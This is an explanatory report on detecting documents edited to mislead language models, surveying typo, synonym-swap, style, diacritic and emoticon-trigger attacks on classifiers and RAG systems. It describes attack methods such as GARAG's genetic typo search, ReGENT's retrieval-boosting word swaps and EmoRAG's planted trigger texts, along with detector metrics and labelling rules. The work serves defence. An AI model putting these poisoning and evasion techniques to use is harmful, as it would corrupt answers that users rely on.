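# Detecting documents edited to mislead language models: what a detector would need and why the problem is open

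## Background: models that read documents, and edits that mislead them

An adversarial edit is a change someone makes to a text so that a language model will err, without changing what the text means to a human reader. It can be as small as two swapped letters. The target model is the one the editor wants to mislead, and a perturbation-aware detector is a program that reports whether a document contains adversarial edits. Real documents also contain many ordinary edits (typos, corrections and changes of style that people make without trying to mislead a model), which the detector must not flag.

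Take a short invented passage about a village clinic, and a question about it: who was the clinic's first doctor?

| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Original | The clinic in Harwell Bridge opened in 1962. Its first doctor, Anna Reyes, saw patients on Tuesdays and Fridays. A second doctor, Paul Lind, joined in 1971 and took over the Friday sessions. |
| With typos | The clinic in Harwell Bridge opend in 1962. Its first doctro, Anna Reyes, saw pateints on Tuesdays and Fridays. A second doctor, Paul Lind, joined in 1971 and took over the Friday sesions. |
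| With synonyms | The clinic in Harwell Bridge started in 1962. Its initial physician, Anna Reyes, treated patients on Tuesdays and Fridays. Another physician, Paul Lind, arrived in 1971 and took over the Friday sessions. |
| Restyled | Harwell Bridge got its clinic back in 1962. Anna Reyes was the doctor to begin with, in on Tuesdays and Fridays, and then in '71 Paul Lind came along as well and took the Fridays off her hands. |

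A person who reads any of the four will answer "Anna Reyes". That makes the edits meaning-preserving: human readers draw the same information from the text afterwards. (A pedant could object that "treated" claims slightly more than "saw". How much drift of that sort to allow is a real question for anyone who has to define the detector's target.)

A language model might answer "Paul Lind" when given one of the edited versions. Cho, Jeong and colleagues (2024) report a real case of this kind of error in *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back*. They scattered typos through a passage about the song "We Are the World", left the names of the people who sang the first verse correctly spelled, and asked a Llama model who sang the first line. The model answered "Michael Jackson", but the passage names him one sentence later, as a singer in the first chorus. The model dates from 2023, so the case shows what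 the failure looks like but not how often current models fail.

Researchers commonly sort such edits by how much of the text they change. *RARE* (2025), a robustness test for systems that look up documents before answering, separates character-level from word-level changes to users' questions. It edits documents by using a language model to translate them into another language and back, which changes the wording throughout but keeps the answer.

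### What a target model does with a document

A classifier takes a text and outputs a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". Typically it computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. An edit misleads a classifier when it changes the scores enough that a wrong label gets the highest one.

A retriever takes a question and a collection of documents, and ranks the documents by how well they fit the question. The retrievers that matter most here do it with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred of them, that an encoder model computes from a text, and training pushes texts of similar meaning towards similar lists. The relevance score of a document $d$ for a question $q$ is then the dot product of their embeddings:

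$$r(d,q)=\mathrm{Enc}(d)\cdot\mathrm{Enc}(q)$$

In a made-up example where embeddings have only two numbers, the question about the first doctor is (1, 2) and the clinic's page is (2, 3). The page's score is 1×2 + 2×3 = 8. A page about another village's clinic, at (3, 2), scores 7. If typos that change none of the facts on the right page move its embedding from (2, 3) to (2, 2), its score falls to 6 and the other village's page ranks first.

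A generator is a language model that writes text. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text based on the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. An edit misleads a generator when it makes a wrong continuation more probable than the right one.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever fetches documents for a question, and a generator answers using both the question and the documents. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) has a chapter on the subject. Course slides from Stanford (2026) give the usual reasons for using RAG. Language models state falsehoods fluently, and they lack both private material, such as medical records or company files, and recent information, such as the result of last week's match. The drawback is that the answer depends on documents that other people wrote and may have edited.

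An edited document can do damage at either stage of a RAG system. It can rank so low that the generator never receives it, or it can outrank the clean original and then mislead the generator. Cho and colleagues designed their attack to do the second. They count an attempt as a success when the edited copy gets a higher relevance score than the clean original and lowers the probability that the generator assigns to the right answer. They note that meeting both conditions does not guarantee a wrong answer. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the attacker's criterion, and because that criterion differs from paper to paper, the rates are often not comparable.

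### Why one letter can matter

Because of tokenization, most language models receive "doctor" and "doctro" as unrelated inputs, even though the two strings look almost the same to a person.

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry has an integer ID, which the model uses to look up a vector in a table. People also call this vector an embedding, but it belongs to one token, whereas a retriever's embedding belongs to a whole text. The vocabulary is based on frequency counts, so common words get their own entries and the tokenizer assembles rarer ones from fragments. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares fourteen tokenizers, with vocabularies of 259 to over 256,000 entries, and lists what several of them do with this typo.

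| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| mBERT (Google) | doctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 (Google, works on single bytes) | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

So a model with GPT-4o's tokenizer receives two vectors instead of one, and neither is the vector that training associated with doctors. Nothing in the input marks the pair as a misspelling. ByT5, the exception in the table, receives the same six vectors with two of them swapped.

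Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the size of this effect across five families of tokenizers. With a tenth of the text corrupted, replacing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting an entire word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. To check that tokenization is a cause here and not just a correlate, they used the same recipe to train one encoder that reads single characters and three that read word fragments, then replaced one character in ten. The character-based encoder kept 70% of its score on clean text in a test of sentence similarity, while the others kept 49 to 55%. These numbers describe the mechanism but give little indication of how bad a chosen edit can be, because the noise was random and an attacker picks the places where a change does most harm.

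The effect of an edit also depends on more than the number of tokens it disturbs. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that disturbed the same number of tokens, word-level changes moved the text's representation about three times as far as character-level changes. An edit can also mislead a model without changing the token boundaries. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in the prompt "The number of days in a week is". Both spellings are single tokens, so a model receives the vector of a different, real word where a human reader sees a typo. The change misled 6 of their 14 small models, which have about a billion parameters each and were trained identically except for the tokenizer.

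After the lookup, the model passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called hidden activations, at every token position. A model can partly undo a typo in these activations. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary definition such as "a young swan" and had them produce the word ("cygnet"). They then inserted stray letters into the definition, turning "young" into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". Since a split alone might disturb a model, they also tested, as a control, "young" spelled correctly but cut into "y" and "oung". Some neurons, which are single units inside a layer, responded more strongly to the misspelling than to either correctly spelled version.

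Tsuji and colleagues then switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to typos. In the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2, accuracy on definitions with one typo fell from 86% to 73%, while switching off equally many random neurons left it at 87%. This is decent evidence that the model repairs typos internally. The evidence for a dedicated typo circuit is weaker, because accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons evidently do more than handle typos. The repair is incomplete even in larger models. The biggest Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored 95% with one typo on questions it had answered perfectly without typos.

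Gemma 2 dates from 2024. Tao and colleagues more recently tested 18 generators, including two from the 2025 Qwen3 family. Character noise still shifted the models' predictions, and the size of the shift varied more between models than it did under word deletion.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector can look for traces of an edit in the text itself or in how a model responds to it. Either way, it usually gives each document a score that should be higher for documents with adversarial edits than for others. Whoever runs the detector sets a threshold, and the detector flags every document that scores above it. Here are ten invented documents, four of them adversarial, with scores from an imaginary detector.

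| Document | Adversarial? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic page with chosen typos | yes | 0.92 |
| Product review with swapped words | yes | 0.81 |
| Badly scanned letter | no | 0.74 |
| News item in an altered style | yes | 0.58 |
| Forum post typed on a phone | no | 0.49 |
| Parish record in old spelling | no | 0.40 |
| Encyclopedia entry with one synonym | yes | 0.35 |
| Recipe | no | 0.22 |
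| Press release | no | 0.15 |
| Textbook page | no | 0.08 |

The true positive rate is the share of adversarially edited documents that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other documents that it flags. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four adversarial documents and one of the six others (the scanned letter), for a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 17%. At a threshold of 0.8, it no longer flags the letter, so the false positive rate falls to zero, but the true positive rate also falls to 50%. At 0.3, it flags all four adversarial documents but also half of the others.

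AUC (area under the curve) summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial document scores higher than a random other document, counting a tie as half. This equals the area under the curve of the true positive rate plotted against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Four adversarial documents and six others make 24 pairs, and the adversarial document scores higher in 20 of them. In the other four, the scanned letter scores higher than the news item and the encyclopedia entry, and the forum post and the parish record each score higher than the encyclopedia entry. So the AUC is 20/24, or about 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1, and one that assigns scores at random gets 0.5 on average.

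A detector can have a high AUC and still catch very little at a low false positive rate. *Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested programs that detect machine-written text, including one with an AUC of 0.92 and another with 0.88 before any attack. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%, the program with an AUC of 0.92 caught 5.4% of the machine-written texts, about as many as random flagging would, while the other caught 81.2%. At a false positive rate of 20% the order reverses, and the program with the higher AUC catches nearly everything. Those detectors are now old, but the same problem can arise with any detector, so someone who can tolerate few false alarms needs to know the true positive rate at a stated low false positive rate. A set of ten documents, six of them innocent, is too small to measure this, because each false alarm raises the false positive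 rate by 17 points.

### Neighbouring detection tasks

Three other kinds of detector sound similar but have different targets. A detector of false content looks for wrong claims, such as the corrupted facts and contradictions that *RAGStress* (2026) plants in a knowledge base, whereas an adversarial edit leaves the claims unchanged. A detector of hidden instructions looks for text meant to give the model orders, and no version of the clinic passage contains any. Detecting machine-written text, the task Wang and colleagues studied, means deciding whether a person or a model wrote the document, which doesn't establish whether anyone edited it to mislead.

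## How far typos, word substitutions and style mislead models

Ordinary typos still reduce language models' accuracy somewhat, including that of models from 2026. Edits chosen to defeat a particular system can reduce it further, but the published success rates for such attacks need careful reading. In one experiment with typos, 70 to 77% of attacks met the researchers' criterion for success, yet the models still answered more than three quarters of the questions correctly.

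### Typos chosen by search

Cho and colleagues ran that experiment with an attack they call GARAG (Genetic Attack on RAG). It starts with a question, a document that answers it, and a generator that answers correctly from that document. GARAG makes many copies of the document with typos in about a fifth of the words. It then recombines and alters the copies that do the most damage, for up to 25 rounds. It uses everyday typos, such as a neighbouring key or a missing last letter, and never changes the words of the answer. Cho and colleagues tested GARAG on five open models from 2023, using two retrievers, DPR and Contriever, and documents from Wikipedia.

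Their two conditions for success, a higher relevance score and a less probable right answer, look like this in symbols, with $d$ for the original document, $d'$ for the edited copy, $q$ for the question and $a$ for the right answer:

$$\frac{e^{r(d,q)}}{e^{r(d',q)}}<1\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{p(a\mid d',q)}{p(a\mid d,q)}<1,$$

where $r$ is the relevance score and $p$ is the probability that the generator assigns to the answer. (The exponentials are there only to keep the first ratio positive.) Any fall in the probability of the right answer meets the second condition, however small. If typos in the clinic passage lowered the probability of "Anna Reyes" from 0.90 to 0.85, the second condition would hold and the model would most likely still answer "Anna Reyes".

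These are the results with Contriever, averaged over three collections of questions. The last column is arithmetic on the two before it.

| Generator | Attacks that met the criterion | Answers that still contained the right one | Wrong answers per successful attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, 7B | 76.6% | 79.6% | 27% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 74.2% | 87.3% | 17% |
| Vicuna, 7B | 73.9% | 76.9% | 31% |
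| Vicuna, 13B | 74.7% | 79.5% | 27% |
| Mistral, 7B | 75.9% | 95.3% | 6% |

The division works because Cho and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy before the attack was 100%, and they gave the model the unedited document when an attack failed. Every wrong answer therefore comes from an attack that met the criterion, and most attacks that met it produced no wrong answer. Results with DPR are similar, with success rates of about 70% and accuracy between 79.3% and 96.5%.

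Cho and colleagues also report an average drop of about 30% in exact match, a stricter score that marks an answer wrong if it adds any words to the expected one. With DPR, Mistral's exact match fell to 66.7%, but 96.5% of its answers still contained the right one, so most of the answers marked wrong were correct but had extra words. However, the search stopped as soon as the model's output no longer matched the expected answer. If a wordy correct answer counted as a mismatch, the search may sometimes have stopped before it found a version that would have led the model to a wrong answer.

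Even on the lenient score, Vicuna 7B got 23% of the questions wrong from documents in which the answer was spelled correctly. That is a serious failure rate, but GARAG tuned each document to one wording of one question, and real users will word their questions differently. Cho and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on one of the three collections by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase the questions after the attack. The attack's success rate fell from 77.5% to 44.1%. Paraphrasing alone lowered exact match by 21 points, to 79.1% with clean documents, and the typos lowered it another 4 points, to 75.1%.

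Cho and colleagues also found that documents with fewer typos did more harm. They suspect that retrievers, which are trained mostly on clean text, rank heavily misspelled documents so low that the generator never receives them. If they're right, a detector has the least need to catch the most visibly damaged documents.

### Swapped words in retrieved documents

Word substitutions leave no misspellings. *The Silent Saboteur*, by Song, Liu and colleagues, describes a 2025 attack of this kind called ReGENT. The attacker can read the documents and query a RAG system, but can't see inside the system or change existing documents. ReGENT takes a document that ranks too low to reach the generator, swaps a few of its words and adds the altered copy to the collection. The attack succeeds if the copy gets into the top three results and the answer changes as the attacker intends.

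Song and colleagues tested this attack on 100 factual questions, where it succeeded if the system answered wrongly, and on 100 controversial topics, where it succeeded if the system's answer took a different side. The attack swapped 3 to 5% of the words, or about four or five in a typical document. Depending on the generator, it succeeded on 40 to 45% of the questions and 41 to 47% of the topics. Song and colleagues describe this as nearly 50% success with one altered document among more than 8.8 million. The 8.8 million seems to apply only to the factual questions, since the benchmark for the controversial topics has about 2,000 documents.

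The rates combine two steps, retrieving the altered copy and answering from it. With Llama-3-8B as the generator, the altered copy reached the top three for 65 of the 100 factual questions, and the answer then went wrong for 45 of those 65. In a second experiment, Song and colleagues ran a version of ReGENT that ignored the generator and only tried to raise the document's relevance score. It succeeded on 40 of the factual questions, compared with 45 for the full version, and on 44 of the topics, compared with 47. With 100 cases each, differences that small could be luck. This suggests that the swaps work mainly by getting the document retrieved, after which the generator may change its answer because of what the document already said. For instance, an essay that argues one side of a controversy can tilt an answer once the system retrieves it, even if the swapped words have no effect on the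 generator.

It's also unclear how many of ReGENT's edits preserve meaning. Song and colleagues call the replacements synonyms, but the candidates include words taken from the question, which may not mean the same as the words they replace. In the clinic passage, changing "a second doctor" to "a first doctor" would bring the text closer to the question about the first doctor and barely change an overall similarity score, but it would change the facts. ReGENT's documents scored above 99% on automatic similarity, and human judges gave them 4.2 to 4.5 out of 5 for being grammatical and harmless. Neither measure shows that a reader would get the same information from the edited text.

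Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, report much larger effects, using edits that clearly change the meaning. A small language model rewrites the retrieved passages, replacing names, dates and other terms of the same type as the answer. The attack inserts five such passages into a system that retrieves five, so they can make up everything the generator receives. Li and colleagues tested the attack with GPT-4o as the generator, on 100 questions from each of three collections.

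| GPT-4o's exact match | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With clean documents | 82% | 97% | 92% |
| With no documents | 67% | 94% | 70% |
| With altered documents, no access to the retriever | 45–68% | 56–78% | 7–48% |

The ranges cover four rewriting models. In eleven of these twelve cases, GPT-4o did worse with the altered documents than with no documents. But a person who relied on the same passages would also get the answers wrong, so under this report's definitions they are planted false content, and the results don't measure the effect of meaning-preserving edits.

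Li and colleagues adopted GARAG's success criterion, so the experiment is still useful as a check on it. In one configuration, 99.2% of attacks on Natural Questions met the criterion and GPT-4o's exact match was 71%. In another, only 76.7% met it, and exact match was 45%. The attack that met the criterion more often therefore lowered GPT-4o's accuracy less. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because the criterion ignores how much the probability of the right answer falls, and because they measured that probability in the small rewriting model, which doesn't respond to text in quite the same way as GPT-4o.

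### Punctuation, emoticons and vowel marks

Some edits change no letters. When Cho and colleagues replaced GARAG's typos with stray punctuation at the edges of words, the attack's success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 77.5% to 86.7%, while exact match stayed about the same (70.1% with typos, 68.9% with punctuation). A detector that only looks for misspelled words could miss these edits.

Emoticons, small faces typed with keyboard characters, can make a retriever return off-topic documents, but only if the user's question contains the same emoticon as the document. In *EmoRAG*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) inserted five off-topic texts with an emoticon into collections of up to millions of texts, then added that emoticon to the questions. Across six retrievers and three collections, the attack worked at least 99.9% of the time. For example, a question about the clinic's first doctor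 with an emoticon in front could bring up a page on bicycle repair that contains the same emoticon.

When the question had no emoticon, or a different one, the retrievers returned none of the planted texts. This makes the attack hard to notice in normal use, but it also means the attack works only if somebody types the trigger. About 83% of the 96 emoticons that Zhou and colleagues tested worked this well. An emoticon at the start of the question had a strong effect, but one placed only at the end had almost none. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that retrievers represent emoticons poorly because they are rare in training data, and that an emoticon at the start shifts the position of every token after it.

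They also conclude that larger retrievers are more vulnerable, but the evidence is thin. On a score from 0 to 1 for how cleanly the planted texts displaced everything else, the small retrievers got 0.96 to 0.99 and the large ones 1.00, which left hardly any room for a difference to show.

Arabic diacritics, another sort of mark, indicate short vowels, and writers usually leave them out. Adding them can leave a word's meaning unchanged, although the wrong ones can change it. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, added diacritics to tweets that five classifiers had to label as positive or negative. The accuracy of some classifiers fell by 92%. Guessing between two labels would be right about half the time, so a fall that steep suggests the marks pushed tweets towards the wrong label. The original tweets contained no diacritics,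 so the classifiers weren't trained on any for this task. The classifiers are also small BERT-type models, an older design that developers train for one task at a time, and the result can't be assumed to hold for current general-purpose models without a new test.

### Tone and style

Rewording affects models too, even when nobody has chosen the wording to cause an error. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited messages from patients and asked four language models for advice. The models, all now old, were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. The edits included typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, a hesitant tone and a "colourful" one. In a colourful tone, a patient might write "I've been absolutely wiped out all week, it's unreal" instead of "I've been more tired than usual this week" (an invented example).

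For each message, Gourabathina and colleagues recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage the problem at home, to come in for a visit, or to get further clinical resources. The table shows how much more often each piece of advice changed after an edit, in percentage points, averaged over the models and two sets of messages.

| Edit | Manage at home | Visit | Further resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
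| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Hesitant tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

The colourful tone had the largest effect on all three, and it moved the advice in a consistent direction. On the question of managing at home, it led to less care 6.5 points more often, meaning that models more often advised patients to look after themselves. Typos made the advice less stable but did not clearly shift it towards less care, since the corresponding figure was 1.0, too small to distinguish from zero.

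The effects of tone and typos are hard to compare directly for two reasons. First, Llama-3-8B wrote the colourful versions, which were 10 to 15% longer than the originals, while the versions with typos were the same length. Some of the effect of tone may therefore come from whatever the rewriting added. Second, tone may carry information in a medical setting. Gourabathina and colleagues cite research that links a patient's tone to how clinicians perceive and treat the patient, so human readers may not take the original and colourful versions to mean quite the same thing.

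In the Arabic experiment, paraphrasing lowered the classifiers' performance by 76% on average. Alajmi and colleagues lowered performance by up to 58% by manipulating only conjunctions, even though words like "and" and "but" carry little of a tweet's content.

### Whether stronger models resist

Ordinary typos mislead models to some extent. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) summarizes earlier tests in which GPT-4 handled misspellings better than other models of its time and came close to human readers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* that typos are still a problem. They put random typos into 10% of the words in questions from four benchmarks, which cover reading a passage, everyday physics, continuing a text and school mathematics. Each typo either replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters.

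| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 (2026), reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026), reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off lost fewer points than the small open models, especially to swapped letters. The two GPT models lost about the same amount, so two years of progress did little to fix this weakness. Reasoning may have made it worse. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to neighbouring-key typos, about as many as the small models did. The GPT figures rest on 100 questions per benchmark, so each has a margin of roughly four points either way. The evidence that reasoning does harm is therefore only suggestive, and the smaller gaps between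 the GPT models mean little.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. When letters were out of order, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 56.9% in mathematics, but only from 87.8% to 81.2% on yes-or-no questions about a passage. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy held steady on passages and dropped by 13 points in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy: a model can often recover what a typo obscured from other words in a passage, but a mathematics problem often states a number only once. Reading passages is the closest of the four tasks to what a RAG system does, so the overall averages probably overstate the effect of random typos on RAG systems.

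Zhu and colleagues trace most of the mathematics failures to numeric tokens, but a typo inside a number would give a human reader the wrong number too, so such an edit doesn't preserve meaning. The sizes of the effects are also less certain than they appear in the main table. There, swapped letters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score by 28 points, but in a control experiment with the same model, benchmark and rate of typos, they lowered it by about 1.

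Heavier damage to the text hurts more models. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), all three models tested did worse on legal questions when every second, third or fourth word had a typo, though some declined much more than others. Model size could explain such differences, but so could training, because developers can train models to handle typos. According to *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces an Arabic-centred model, the developers had native speakers write questions with misspellings or false premises and used variants of them in fine-tuning.

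Stronger models have less of an advantage against chosen edits. When Cho and colleagues ran GARAG against GPT-3.5, the attack met its criterion 50 to 60% of the time, and exact match stayed between 83.6% and 88.2%, compared with 70.1% to 76.8% for Llama 2 7B on the same collection. GPT-3.5 did better, but it is far too old to represent today's models. The gap nearly closes with word substitutions. Song and colleagues succeeded against GPT-4o for 40 of the factual questions and 43 of the topics, compared with 45 and 47 for Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model. This makes sense if ReGENT works mainly by misleading the retriever, since a better generator can't do much about which documents it receives.

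*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest contrast between unguided and guided edits. It tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on classifying spam, hateful posts, toxic comments and false news. An older attack, which inserts typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without regard to why the model chose its label, fooled the two models at most 1.15% of the time. Rewrites guided by feedback on the model's decisions fooled GPT-4o 25% to 97% of the time, depending on the task and the version of the attack.

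It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from better-chosen edits and how much from larger ones. Sultana and colleagues relied on a language model to judge whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. Llama-3-70B gave high similarity scores to many rewrites that kept only fragments of the message. GPT-4o was a more reliable judge, but even with it, a post that no longer looks hateful to the classifier may have become less hateful. Still, GPT-4o almost completely withstood the unguided edits and often failed against the guided ones, so resistance to unguided edits did not predict resistance to guided ones. Similarly, GPT-5.4 lost 5 to 15 points to random typos, but an attacker who chose the typos might cause a larger loss.

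## Deciding what the detector must flag

Researchers usually define an adversarial document by its effect on a model. Suppose someone edits a document $d$ into $d'$, and a model $M$ answers a question $q$ from each version. Write $M(q,d)$ for the model's answer and $A(q,d)$ for the answer that a careful human reader would take from the same document. Then $d'$ is adversarial if

$$d'\equiv d,\qquad M(q,d)=A(q,d),\qquad M(q,d')\neq A(q,d'),$$

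where $d'\equiv d$ means that the two versions have the same meaning. The misspelled clinic page meets all three conditions if the model answered "Anna Reyes" from the original and "Paul Lind" from the version with typos. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, use essentially this definition for classifiers.

Other definitions compare the new answer with something else. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sort the definitions into three groups in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, and an honest correction shows how the groups differ. Suppose the clinic page gave the opening year as 1926 by mistake, an editor corrects it to 1962, and the model reports whichever year the page gives.

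| Definition | An edit is adversarial if the new answer differs from | Verdict on the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction change | the model's old answer (1926) | adversarial |
| Corrupted instance | the right answer for the old text (1926) | adversarial |
| Error region | the right answer for the new text (1962) | not adversarial |

The three comparisons agree whenever the model was right at first and the edit leaves the right answer unchanged. The formal definition above requires both conditions, so it gives the same result with any of the three. When these conditions are not assumed, Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that this definition is hard to apply in practice, because usually nobody has labelled the edited input and its right answer is therefore unknown.

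When the output is free text, "wrong" becomes a matter of degree. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, propose a score for machine translation. Let $s$ be the similarity between the original and edited input, from 0 to 1, and let $t$ and $t'$ be the quality of the translation before and after the edit. The attack succeeds if

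$$s+\frac{t-t'}{t}>1,$$

which means that the edit damaged the output more than it damaged the input. If the quality falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the fraction is 0.25. An edit with an input similarity of 0.9 then scores 1.15 and counts as a success, while one with a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.95 and doesn't. The weakness of adding the two is that an edit with a similarity of only 0.5 also passes if it ruins the translation thoroughly enough. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers and using the sum only where a single figure is necessary.

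### What a deployed detector lacks

A researcher who runs an attack has everything the formal definition requires. A deployed detector receives $d'$ and often nothing else.

The detector may not have the original document. The operator can sometimes find it. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, and attacks such as ReGENT add an altered copy to the collection without removing the clean one. But if someone wrote a document from scratch and chose its wording to mislead a model, no clean version exists.

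The detector may not have the user's question, since operators often screen documents before anyone asks one. Yet whether a document should be flagged can depend heavily on the question's exact wording. For example, the typo attack by Cho and colleagues succeeded far less often after GPT-3.5 reworded the questions.

The operator almost by definition lacks the right answer, because an operator who had it could give it to the user without consulting a model. Even researchers' answer lists contain mistakes. In one example from Cho and colleagues, the question is which US state is the third-largest, and the listed answers are California and Alaska, although Alaska is the largest.

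Finally, the detector needs a way to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. People can compare a few hundred pairs but not millions of documents, so most attacks and datasets rely on software, which makes mistakes.

### Four labelling rules

With so much missing, whoever builds a detector needs a workable rule for which documents it should flag. There are four obvious candidates:

- *Any edit*: flag every document that someone has edited.
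- *Effect*: flag a document if the edit changes the model's answer.
- *Intent*: flag a document if someone chose the edit to mislead a model.
- *Intent and success*: flag a document only if someone chose the edit to mislead a model and it did.

The literature contains versions of the last three. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) defines adversarial examples by effect, as inputs within some distance of the original that change the predicted class. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) defines them by intent, as modified texts that "aim to change the decision" of a model. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) complain that attack papers share no definition of success. Their introduction describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to fool a model, and the definition they propose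 also requires the input to fool the model.

Four cases separate the rules.

| Case | Any edit | Effect | Intent | Intent and success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An accidental typo flips an answer | flag | flag | pass | pass |
| A chosen typo fails to change the answer | flag | pass | flag | pass |
| An honest correction changes the answer from wrong to right | flag | flag | pass | pass |
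| A chosen edit misleads model A but not model B | flag | flag for A only | flag | flag for A only |

All the disagreements come from two properties of an edit, its origin and its effect.

| | Answer changed | Answer unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ordinary edit** | Accidental typo that flips an answer; honest correction | Most typos, corrections and rewordings |
| **Chosen edit** | Successful attack | Failed attack |

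The effect rule covers the left column, the intent rule covers the bottom row, and the combined rule covers only the successful attacks. An attack that misleads one model but not another belongs in the bottom-left cell for the first model and the bottom-right cell for the second. The formal definition differs slightly from all three rules. It excludes the honest correction, because the correction changes the meaning, but includes the accidental typo, because it has no condition about who made the edit or why. The missing condition makes no difference in a laboratory, where the researcher makes every edit on purpose.

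Flagging every edit would not work for ordinary collections, because nearly every published document has had typos, corrections or both. When Cho and colleagues ran a grammar checker over their clean Wikipedia passages, it found errors in about half of them. Flagging every edit does suit documents that nobody should have altered, such as an archived contract, but the owner can check those by comparing the file with a stored copy.

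Anyone with the question, the model and both versions of the document can test the effect rule directly, but its labels depend on the model as well as the document. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) ran several attacks on two classifiers of abusive comments, RoBERTa and a version of BERT that ignores capitalization. Both models are old and small, but the point doesn't depend on their age. An attack that replaces letters with accented ones changed RoBERTa's label in 99 to 100% of cases and BERT's in only 1 to 13%. Once a filter had turned the accented letters back into plain ones, the rate for RoBERTa fell to between 5 and 17%. So a small text-cleaning step can decide whether such a document counts as adversarial.

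The attack searched for new edits against each model, so those rates don't come from identical documents. Capitalization shows more clearly that an edit's effect depends on the model. People sometimes write "democRATs" for "democrats". A model that ignores capitals receives the same input either way, so the edit can't mislead it, but it may mislead a model that distinguishes capitals. An operator who labels documents by their effect therefore has to retest all of them whenever the model changes.

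Labels based on intent stay the same when the model or question changes, but the text doesn't record anyone's intent. Le and colleagues collected over 600,000 altered spellings that people had written online, for emphasis, as insults or for other reasons, and built an attack from them. They checked its spellings of five offensive words against Reddit and found that at least 50 different commenters had used 82% of them. The overlap is high because the attack was built from spellings people already used, but it means that the same string can be a joke in one comment and an attempt to get past a moderation filter in another. A detector that only has the string can't distinguish the two.

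Failed attacks, which can be common, are a second difficulty for the intent rule. The most cautious of the four attacks that Yoo and colleagues ran on BERT succeeded on only 11% of film reviews and 5% of news items. They discarded the failures in their main experiments, which they note is unrealistic. When they also counted failed attempts as adversarial, their detector's AUC dropped sharply for the two subtler attacks. Some of the failures were nearly identical to clean text, so there was little for any detector to find.

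Yoo and colleagues give a good reason why failed attacks can matter. A company that counts positive and negative reviews wants to know what real customers think. If someone plants a doctored review, it distorts the count even when the classifier labels it correctly, so the company would want to discard it.

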